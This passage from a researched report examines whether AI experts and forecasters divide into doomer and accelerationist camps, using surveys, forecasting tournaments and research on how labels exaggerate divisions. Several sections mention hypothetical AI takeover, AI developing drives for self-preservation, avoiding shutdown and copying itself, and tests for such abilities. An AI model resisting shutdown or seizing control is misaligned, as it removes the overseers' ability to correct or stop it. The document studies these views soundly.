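| Indifferent | Low benefits, low risks | 6% | 0.2% |
| Outside the supportive and sceptical classes | | 56% | 69.9% |

The two analyses appear to use different methods. Bao's dissertation describes a latent class analysis, for which Bao grouped the seven possible answers into three: unlikely, somewhat likely, and likely or more. In their article, O'Donovan and colleagues call their method latent profile analysis, which is closely related but uses average scores instead of categories. The dissertation also left out about 150 of the 2,352 respondents, who were in the arts and humanities or said their work had nothing to do with AI, while the article gives its sample size as 2,352.

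The change in method probably explains most of the change in shares. Someone who answered "somewhat likely" to most of the risks could easily count as a mild sceptic in one analysis and as ambiguous in the other. The sceptical class halved and the ambiguous class tripled, which suggests that the boundaries between these classes are unclear and that the 70% figure for people outside the two camp-like classes is less reliable than it looks. The dissertation's 56% is the more cautious figure. In both analyses, a majority falls outside the camp-like classes, and the ambivalent class is the largest.

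A comparison with the American public also suggests that hope and worry about AI are not opposite ends of one scale. In the 2020 survey of the public, people rated the chance that AI would strengthen the economy at 3.7 out of 7 on average, while the scientists rated it at 5.2. For the chance that AI would give some people too much power, the averages were 5.1 for the public and 5.2 for the scientists. The scientists were therefore much more hopeful than the public about the economy, but about as worried about concentrated power.

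Some evidence favours a single scale. PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* describes a study in which AI experts and members of the public rated future AI scenarios. In both groups, the more beneficial people thought a scenario was, the less risky they thought it. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, in which people let one overall feeling, good or bad, settle both judgments. But the experts' ratings also ranged from very positive to very negative depending on the scenario. A researcher could be enthusiastic about one use of AI and deeply opposed to another, so a single scale might work for classifying judgments of a particular use but not for classifying people.

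The supportive and sceptical classes also seem to differ in more than their views about AI. The sceptics were the most left-leaning of Bao's five classes on both economic and social issues, and they paid more attention to political news than the supporters. The supporters were more inclined to agree that scientists know best what is good for the public. DiMaggio and colleagues called this alignment of opinions with other identities consolidation. It is mild here because even the supporters, on average, placed themselves left of centre.

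Bao's survey is weaker evidence about fear of extinction, because a scientist who thinks AI will displace workers and worsen inequality would count as seeing high risk even if they considered a robot takeover absurd. Its ambivalent class is therefore not a group of people who both hope for utopia and fear extinction, although the worried optimists in Grace and colleagues' survey come close to that.

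### Two views of what AI is

Field's survey is the best evidence for two camps among AI researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, and Field looked at which answers went together. Respondents who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". Others expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field calls this view "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

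If AI is a tool, the danger comes from whoever is using it, and an off switch is a sufficient remedy. But an AI agent that pursues its own ends may have a reason to stop people from using the switch. Disagreement about whether AI will be a tool or an agent could therefore lead to disagreement about nearly everything else, and Field suggests that it does.

The professional groups also differed. AI safety researchers averaged 1.57 out of 5 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, which is close to strong disagreement. Academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57, both near the neutral score of 3, so no group was at the opposite extreme. However, there were only about eight safety researchers, judging by the percentages Field reports, and most of them came from the fellowship programme in Cambridge where Field was working.

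Field concludes that experts "cluster into two viewpoints", but the analysis shows that beliefs cluster, and the people who hold them may not. Field drew a network linking any two beliefs that had a statistically significant correlation of at least 0.25. At a correlation of 0.25, one belief accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. If the two beliefs were jointly normally distributed, with no separate camps, about 42% of people would still be above the median on one and below it on the other. Many of Field's links may be stronger than this minimum, but a population without camps could produce a similar network. To show that there are two kinds of researcher, we would have to group respondents by their whole pattern of answers, as Bao did, and Field's 111 respondents are too few to do that with any confidence.

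In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently think that the danger is exaggerated and still want competent people to work on it, but the two-camp picture would put these respondents on both sides.

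Field found that 57% of respondents agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that we should care about. This belief had little connection with the other beliefs in the survey, so knowing whether someone thinks of AI as a tool or as an agent would not help much in predicting whether they hold it.

Field also argues that people hold the tool view because they haven't read the safety literature. Only 21% of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

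The causation could easily run the other way, because people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. Field's one experiment gives the explanation little support. Respondents read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and then rated the nine statements again. Their opinions barely changed, whichever text they had read. But a few minutes of reading is a weak treatment, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so we can't conclude that knowledge makes no difference.

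### What researchers want done

Researchers with mixed beliefs might still divide neatly over how fast AI should progress, the issue that gives accelerationists their name. Grace and colleagues asked respondents which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. They told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so nobody had to worry about falling behind a rival.

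| Preferred rate of progress | Share |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Researchers disagree about how fast AI should progress, with 35% wanting slower progress and 39% wanting it faster. But four in five chose the current speed or something slightly different, and the answers have a single broad peak. The profession would look divided if the only options were speeding AI up and slowing it down. The answers score about 0.29 on the Esteban–Ray measure of polarisation. In the earlier comparison, an even spread over all five answers scored 0.32, and a population split between the two ends scored 1.00.

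Respondents were much less divided on safety research. Grace and colleagues found that 70% wanted society to give it a higher priority, up from 49% in their 2016 survey. Even if all the other respondents wanted this, more than half of the net optimists must have wanted it too, so optimism about the long run doesn't make people indifferent to safety.

The agreement is shallower than that 70% suggests, because Grace and colleagues defined safety research broadly, as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI. They also asked about Stuart Russell's worry that an advanced AI might follow its instructions to the letter and still defeat their purpose. More than half of the respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

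Bao's classes allow a more direct test of whether someone's camp predicts their policy views. The table gives average agreement with four statements, from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Supportive | Ambivalent | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing AI quickly matters more than protecting society from its unknown risks | 2.70 | 2.29 | 1.83 |
| Regulating AI may significantly slow important scientific progress | 3.35 | 3.32 | 2.95 |
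| Existing regulations for AI applications are sufficient | 2.60 | 2.19 | 1.87 |
| AI applications will have unintended consequences | 3.89 | 4.43 | 4.58 |

Supporters are keener on speed than sceptics and more content with existing regulations, as the two-camp picture predicts. But even supporters lean against the view in the first row, which is close to a definition of accelerationism, and they lean towards thinking that existing regulations are insufficient. The classes are mostly on the same side and differ in how strongly they hold these views.

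The ambivalent scientists agree with the supporters that regulation may slow down science, but they are nearly as sure as the sceptics that AI will have unintended consequences. A legislator who treated them as moderate supporters or moderate sceptics would therefore misjudge them on one of these questions.

Field's data fit the two-camp picture better on the question of when to build AGI. Respondents chose between never building it, building it eventually but not soon, building it soon, and developing more powerful systems as fast as possible. One of the strongest correlations in the survey was between these preferences and how seriously people took the risk. People who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 out of 5 on the statement that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. Knowing how dangerous a researcher thinks AI is therefore helps predict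 when they want AGI built, but it is less useful for predicting their views on safety research or regulation, where people with different fears often want similar things.

Two other expert surveys, both published in 2025, suggest the same. In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues reported that 76% of AI experts expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected harm. Only 24% of American adults expected to benefit. The experts were also far more positive than the public about AI's effect on how people do their jobs. Yet O'Donovan and colleagues note that both groups wanted more regulation. If optimism about AI went with opposition to regulation, the experts should have been much less keen on it than the public.

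The other survey, of 475 AAAI members, found that 77% would prioritize designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. It also found that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, which gave them a reason other than fear to be unenthusiastic about a race to AGI.

### The age of the answers

All of these surveys were done before the models of 2026 came out. Bao's scientists responded more than half a year before ChatGPT was released, Grace and colleagues' respondents in October 2023, and Pew's experts in 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues published their survey in March 2026, but did it in the summer of 2024. The surveys are good evidence that the two-camp picture was wrong about researchers when it became popular, but weaker evidence of what researchers think now.

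Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, researchers' forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. Over the same period, the average probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Part of that change might reflect the wider range of venues in 2023, although researchers from the two original conferences answered much like everyone else. Faster progress evidently does not automatically make researchers doomers, and it may not make them accelerationists either.

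Researchers could also have become more divided. Those who expected powerful AI to be far away had little need to decide whether it would be a tool or an agent, and more of them may have taken a side since then. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 and announced in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. They seem not to be out yet, since that announcement is still the newest post on its blog. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical from year to year, so the results would show whether the worried optimists were still about a third of the field in 2024, though not whether they are today.

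## What surveys of forecasters and AI safety specialists show

Most participants in the surveys of AI researchers answer only once. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, asks the same forecasters month after month. It has also twice asked people who disagree about AI to debate each other, and recorded whether anyone changed their mind.

### A panel of forecasters

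The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025, and the institute plans to run it for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three surveys, or waves. By then, 339 experts had completed at least one: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The policy specialists included staff of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, and of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology. The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments.

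LEAP pays experts up to $2,000 a year and gives prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, so these answers probably reflect more thought than the quick percentages researchers give in a one-off questionnaire.

Of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's lists, 280 (7%) completed a survey. People with ties to effective altruism, which the institute defined to include anyone who works on AI safety or existential risk, made up 14% of the list but 28% of expert respondents. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the list but 8% of expert respondents. Doomers and accelerationists should be most concentrated in these two groups, if they are concentrated anywhere. When Murphy and colleagues weighted the responses to match each group's share of the list, the results hardly changed, which suggests that neither group's forecasts are very far from everyone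 else's. Weighting can't correct for differences between the people who joined and similar people who refused.

Many LEAP questions ask for a quantity, such as the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. Each forecaster gives a middle estimate, a low estimate that they think the result has a one-in-four chance of falling below, and a high estimate that they think it has a one-in-four chance of exceeding. Murphy and colleagues used these ranges to separate each person's uncertainty from the disagreement between people. Across all such questions, the experts' own uncertainty made up 49% of the total variation in forecasts, and disagreement between them made up the other 51%.

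On work hours, for example, a quarter of experts gave a middle estimate of 9% or less, and a quarter gave 30% or more. The typical expert's own low and high estimates were 9% and 28%, so that expert's range of plausible outcomes was about as wide as the range of opinion across the panel.

Two blocs that were each nearly certain of their positions would not produce these results, because disagreement would then account for almost all of the variation. Suppose all the disagreement came from two blocs of equal size, with everyone in a bloc giving the same middle estimate. For disagreement to account for half of the variation, the two estimates would have to differ by twice the standard deviation of each person's uncertainty. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve, members of each bloc would see a 16% chance that the result would land closer to the other bloc's estimate than to their own.

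One expert said a set of forecasts reflected "the ambivalence I feel between competing narratives". In one, people have overhyped AI and developers will run out of good training data. In the other, humans cling to the idea that only living things can be intelligent, despite growing evidence against it.

Experts still disagree a lot. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems (famous open questions in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. Members of the public seem slightly more divided into camps than the experts, because each person's own uncertainty accounted for only 37% of the variation in the public's forecasts. Some of the remaining 63% may come from people understanding the questions differently.

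The experts' disagreements did not follow their professions. Murphy and colleagues compared the answers of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, two groups at a time on each question. They found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. Neither scepticism about AI progress among economists nor enthusiasm among AI company staff was consistent. Most of the groups had only about 70 people, though, so the comparisons could have missed moderate differences.

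### How forecasts moved in nine months

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and repeated a question from the first. The question uses a scale invented by the American forecaster Nate Silver, who compares technologies to earthquakes. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards; level 8, of the century, like electricity; level 9, of the millennium, like agriculture; and level 10 is on a par with the rise of humans. Forecasters gave a probability for each possible level of AI's impact by 2040, and the institute averaged the answers within each group.

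| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Forecasts rose in all three groups, most of all among superforecasters. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their original forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Some of the 74% could still have changed their minds a good deal, because one point on this scale separates credit cards from electricity.

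In the first wave, 38% of these experts thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level, and in the eighth 53% did. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". More people were choosing the same level, whereas the two ends of the scale should have been filling up if forecasters were splitting into people who think AI is mostly hype and people who think it will transform everything. However, the scale measures only the size of AI's effects, so a doomer and an accelerationist could both choose level 10.

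The institute also asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

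The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century, so it makes the experts sound surer than they were. For example, someone who sees an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives by 2100, sees about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

The panel also gave these dates before the models of late 2026 came out, and AI was already progressing faster than some of the panel's forecasts. The evaluation group METR measures AI models by how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks they can finish. The median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR announced that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

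In the eighth wave, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public thought AI would probably have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Among the experts, 72.7% thought AI would make people better at solving problems, and 68.4% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. At least 41% of the experts must therefore have expected both, the same mixture of hope and worry that Bao found among scientists.

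### The misreported scenario question

One widely quoted LEAP result was based on a misreported survey question. Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by the end of 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer. But LEAP had asked what percentage of its panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of what had happened. A predicted share of votes is different from a probability, just as a candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote does not necessarily have a 55% chance of winning.

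In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal showed how a forecaster's probability of rapid progress can differ from the share of the panel they expect to vote for it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 10% to do so if it doesn't. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. Another forecaster could give the same answer because they think the panel is very bad at judging progress.

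Respondents may also have understood the question differently. It was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering with a probability. The 23% is probably an average of answers to different questions, so it isn't a reliable measure of how many experts expect rapid progress or how strongly they expect it.

The institute corrected the wording. Its researchers defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true, so a panel vote gives them something to score forecasts against. titotal accepted that some questions need to work this way but wanted LEAP to also ask people directly for their own probabilities. Both sides agreed that the mistake affected one question out of 18 and didn't undermine the rest of the paper. The mistake doesn't affect the split between uncertainty and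 disagreement, which comes from questions where forecasters gave ranges. LEAP's later question about AGI is clearer because it asks for the probability that a majority of the panel will agree, although the answer still depends on how much a forecaster trusts the panel.

### Four months of argument

Most of LEAP's early questions were about what AI will be able to do and how many people will use it. On whether AI will cause a catastrophe, the question that gives doomers their name, the Forecasting Research Institute found two groups that held to their views.

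In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and about 2%. Individual estimates varied widely. Leaving out a few people who answered zero, nine in ten estimates of extinction from AI lay between about one in a million and 37%.

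Participants had a financial reason to persuade each other, but neither side moved the other much in four months of discussion, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The tournament's original report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), called this lack of convergence the most puzzling scientific question the project raised, because the forecasters had exchanged millions of words. Later events have not settled the disagreement, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

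The institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023 to find out why people had not converged, and published it as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in effective altruism recommended the 11 specialists in the concerned group. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read, forecast and argued, online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

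| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

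The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates. Three of the six concerned participants who did so said it was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out, so the change was not mainly due to argument.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because members of each group could summarise the other's arguments well. This is the strongest evidence for the two-camp picture so far, because two informed groups with plenty of time still ended up with estimates more than 150 times apart.

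The variance measure used for LEAP understates the practical importance of the gap. If half of the participants said 20% and half said 0.12%, disagreement would account for only about 11% of the total variation, because someone who says 20% is still very unsure whether a catastrophe will happen. But a 20% chance of permanent ruin would justify much more spending and delay than a 0.12% chance.

### What the two groups disagreed about

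Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They also gave similar odds of severe harm within the next thousand years, which the institute defined as human extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group put most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole millennium, so much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics also expected humans to remain in charge for four centuries longer than the concerned group did.

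The institute's researchers looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups' views closer together. They asked people how likely an event was and how high they would put the risk if it did or didn't happen. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

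One reason the effect is so small is that good forecasters have already allowed for both answers. Another is that the two groups wanted different evidence. The sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical argument and would respond mainly to demonstrations, such as an AI seeking power or the development of new lethal technologies. The concerned group cared more about the success of alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Near-term economic effects and most kinds of progress in AI's abilities, which are prominent in the public debate, did little to change either group's views.

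Deeper disagreements came up repeatedly over how soon AI would greatly surpass people in every relevant domain, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Behind these lay two starting points that no single piece of news would overturn. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the history of large mammals, many of which died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continent.

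But the sceptics were not accelerationists. One wrote that for them "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die the same way they would to a 25% chance. A third objected to being called a sceptic because they considered themselves concerned about the risk. The project gives good evidence of a lasting split over the odds of catastrophe this century, but it doesn't show that people who think the odds are low want AI to develop faster.

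It also doesn't show how many people belong to each side, because the institute chose participants who were far apart, and many people fall between them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert in LEAP's ninth wave put the chance by 2100 of a less extreme AI catastrophe, one that kills a tenth of humanity, at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

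Superforecasters no longer seem sceptical about the speed of AI progress. In the spring of 2026 they expected AGI slightly earlier than LEAP's experts did, and gave almost the same forecast of AI's impact by 2040. The two groups may still disagree about the risk of catastrophe, as they did in 2023, when they already agreed that very capable AI would arrive this century.

### Inside the doomer camp

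People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree widely about how likely it is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists some well-known estimates, from 0% for LeCun, through about 50% for Hinton and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, to almost 100% for Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton's estimate is about as far from Yudkowsky's as it is from LeCun's.

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The most common answers were in the twenties, with a second, smaller cluster at 50% and above. Nine people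 answered 70% or more.

The median AI safety leader thinks humanity is three times as likely to survive and keep some control as not. The standard deviation of the leaders' estimates was 24 percentage points, so disagreement between them accounts for only about a quarter of the total variation, and each leader's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

Some of the spread comes from the wording of the question. It covered every cause of disaster, not just AI, and one respondent thought most of the risk lay in consequences of technological progress such as nuclear war. "Disempowerment" was also open to interpretation, so two people who expect the same future could give very different numbers. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if humans' considered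 preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if humans as they exist today were gone.

The leaders agreed more about when AGI would arrive. They defined it as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including manual work. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. AI safety leaders do look like a distinct group on timing, because LEAP's experts expected AGI much later, in 2050 if it comes this century, even though their definition left out physical work.

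But the leaders who expected AGI sooner were only weakly inclined to see more risk, with a correlation of 0.25 between early dates and high estimates of risk. The leaders also leaned slightly against giving more of the field's resources to the danger of AI taking over, the scenario that outsiders most associate with doomers.

The organisers invited people who already work on existential risk, and did not intend the group to represent everyone who worries about AI. Some people are missing because they did not want their answers published. Critics also pointed out that the results had little or no input from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, founded by Yudkowsky), campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers, and people who study the risks from many AI systems interacting. Including more of them would probably have widened the spread in both directions, since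 Yudkowsky's school is the most pessimistic and many academics are relatively unworried.

Interviews from a few years earlier show the views behind these numbers. *Big Picture AI Safety*, an article on the website of the research organisation FAR AI, reports on interviews with 17 AI safety specialists, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer picked them for variety of opinion and background, seniority and how easy they were to reach. All took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from MIRI was available, which matters because several interviewees criticised it.

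In the usual story of AI catastrophe, someone builds a capable AI whose goals differ from its operator's, and the AI seizes control to achieve its goals. Seven interviewees accepted this story to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. The rest didn't necessarily reject it, since the interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone. Several worried instead about misuse, or about a slower decline in which inequality grows, institutions collapse and people gradually lose influence over their own societies. That decline could happen without any single AI turning against people, and switching off a rogue AI would not prevent it.

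They also disagreed about the technology. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a scaled-up language model with some improvements, and four expected something quite different. Daniel Filan, one of the four, recalled that when the Go-playing program AlphaGo was the exciting breakthrough, many people thought general intelligence would look like AlphaGo. Four thought that progress would become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely. Four stressed the danger of carelessness at the companies with proprietary models, while another worried more about people misusing open-source ones.

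When the interviewer asked what mistakes the AI safety community had made, the answers had little in common. Some thought it relied too heavily on theory, or had put people off with extreme views. Others said it had ignored government policy for too long. Some blamed it for encouraging a race between the leading AI companies by supporting them, and others thought it had been wrong to call for a pause.

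## Why the debate looks more divided than the surveys

Most of the researchers and forecasters in these surveys hold mixed or uncertain views, yet newspapers, podcasts and social media often present two camps. Psychologists have found habits that could make a range of opinion look like a split. People tend to reduce graded evidence to two categories, and labels then make the categories seem further apart. People may also hear more from those with strong views, and they often misjudge their own colleagues' views. Only some of this research is about AI.

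### Counting sides

In *The Binary Bias*, Fisher and Keil (2018) report that people summarising evidence tend to count how much of it falls on each side of a midpoint and neglect how far from it the evidence falls. In one of their experiments, 605 people each read 17 claims on a single topic. One claim, for example, was that a group of scientists had found that a new medication made hunger twice as likely, and another was that a different group had found that it made hunger four times less likely. Participants then rated their overall impression.

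Fisher and Keil gave each set of claims an "imbalance score", the number of positive claims minus the number of negative ones, with weak and strong claims counting equally. The score was associated with people's overall impressions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information*. Suppose someone reads four weak claims that a drug increases hunger and three strong claims that it reduces hunger. The score is +1, so a reader who relied on it alone would conclude that the drug makes people slightly hungrier, though the stronger evidence is that it reduces hunger. Fisher and Keil found the same bias with bar charts, menu prices and factories' carbon emissions, in six studies with 1,851 participants.

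Sorting AI researchers into two sides would make them look sharply divided. In Grace and colleagues' survey, about as many preferred faster progress as slower progress, but many wanted only a small change or none.

Something similar may have happened in a headline about the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that 54% of the researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were roughly equal, and 9% thought the risks outnumbered the benefits. The article describes the researchers as optimistic or neutral on the whole, but someone who read only the headline would think they were more evenly divided.

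Fisher and Keil did not test opinions about AI. Their materials had a natural midpoint, since a drug either increases hunger or reduces it, but estimates of p(doom) have none. Someone who draws the line between calm and alarm at 1% will count many more doomers than someone who draws it at 50%, and the two may argue about how divided the experts are without noticing that their lines differ.

### Exaggerating the gap

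Labels can distort people's judgments even of things they can see. In 1963 the psychologists Henri Tajfel and Alan Wilkes asked people to estimate the lengths of eight lines, each a little longer than the last. Some participants saw the four shorter lines labelled A and the four longer ones labelled B. Others saw no labels, or labels assigned at random. The first group exaggerated the difference between the longest A line and the shortest B line, which is known as the accentuation effect.

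Tajfel and Wilkes found weaker evidence that labels make members of the same group look more alike. De Leeuw (2016) notes in *The Effects of Categorization on Perceptual Judgment* that later experiments have found both effects when people learn new categories. Psychologists call these effects compression, where differences within a category seem smaller, and expansion, where differences between categories seem larger.

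A replication with Belgian and American participants, *On the Role of Familiarity with Units of Measurement in Categorical Accentuation*, found that the labels had more influence when people gave their estimates in an unfamiliar unit, such as inches for the Belgians. Few people have practice judging probabilities of human extinction, so p(doom) is a very unfamiliar unit. If the result carries over, the word "doomer" should affect people's impression of a 10% estimate more than the word "tall" affects their impression of someone's height.

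AFP's guide to the camps could be an example of compression, since it lists Amodei and Yudkowsky under the same heading though their estimates of p(doom) are far apart. But limited space could also explain the grouping. The experiments on lines make it plausible that the labels distort people's view of the AI debate, but they do not measure how much.

### Who gets heard

People who follow the debate on podcasts hear something close to two camps. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several AI models to extract guests' conclusions about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview series mostly about science and technology, between 2018 and March 2026. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and only 16 neutral. By contrast, a third of the conclusions about how AI will affect human relationships were neutral.

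This is the best evidence that prominent voices are more divided than the profession, but the result partly reflects the method. The AI models sorted each conclusion into optimistic, neutral or pessimistic, so a mildly worried guest counted the same as one who was sure of disaster. A guest who supplied several conclusions was also counted several times. If the interviewer had asked for probabilities, some guests might have given weight to both very good and very bad outcomes, as most of Grace and colleagues' respondents did.

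Evidence that newspapers favour the extremes is weaker. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, which itself argues that the press spread panic, cites a Columbia University study from May 2023 that found early coverage of ChatGPT swung between extreme utopian and dystopian depictions. It also cites an analysis of British coverage from early 2023 that found headlines were often sensational and tended to focus on warnings.

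Other studies describe calmer press coverage. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, 2026) analysed 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, and found that they were generally cautious and covered everyday uses more than speculative futures. Coverage was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. However, the articles date from the year before the boom in generative AI, when few newspaper readers had heard of doomers. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. Their journalists often treated AI's arrival as inevitable and its course as uncertain, and often compared it to nuclear weapons or climate change. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the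 AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage with an economic slant.

The largest study suggests that the US press may be dividing along party lines over which AI risks matter, rather than into doomers and accelerationists. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used an AI model to classify the harms they described. Socioeconomic and environmental harms came up most. In the United States, both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets reported risks, but the left-leaning ones wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental harms, while the right-leaning ones wrote most about malicious actors and misuse. The sample leaves out articles behind paywalls, so it may miss many of the newspapers and magazines that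 made "doomer" a familiar word.

These studies mostly measured tone and topic, so they offer little evidence for the claim that loud voices dominate, which is about whom reporters quote. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote that researchers' views are "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". This is an informed impression rather than a finding, because their survey measured what researchers think, not who appears in the news.

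Coverage of extreme AI risks doesn't necessarily push readers to one side of the debate. SciTechDaily reports that a 2025 study by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people who read apocalyptic warnings about AI remained just as aware of its present harms. Readers can apparently share the worries of both doomers and realists, even when commentators present them as rivals.

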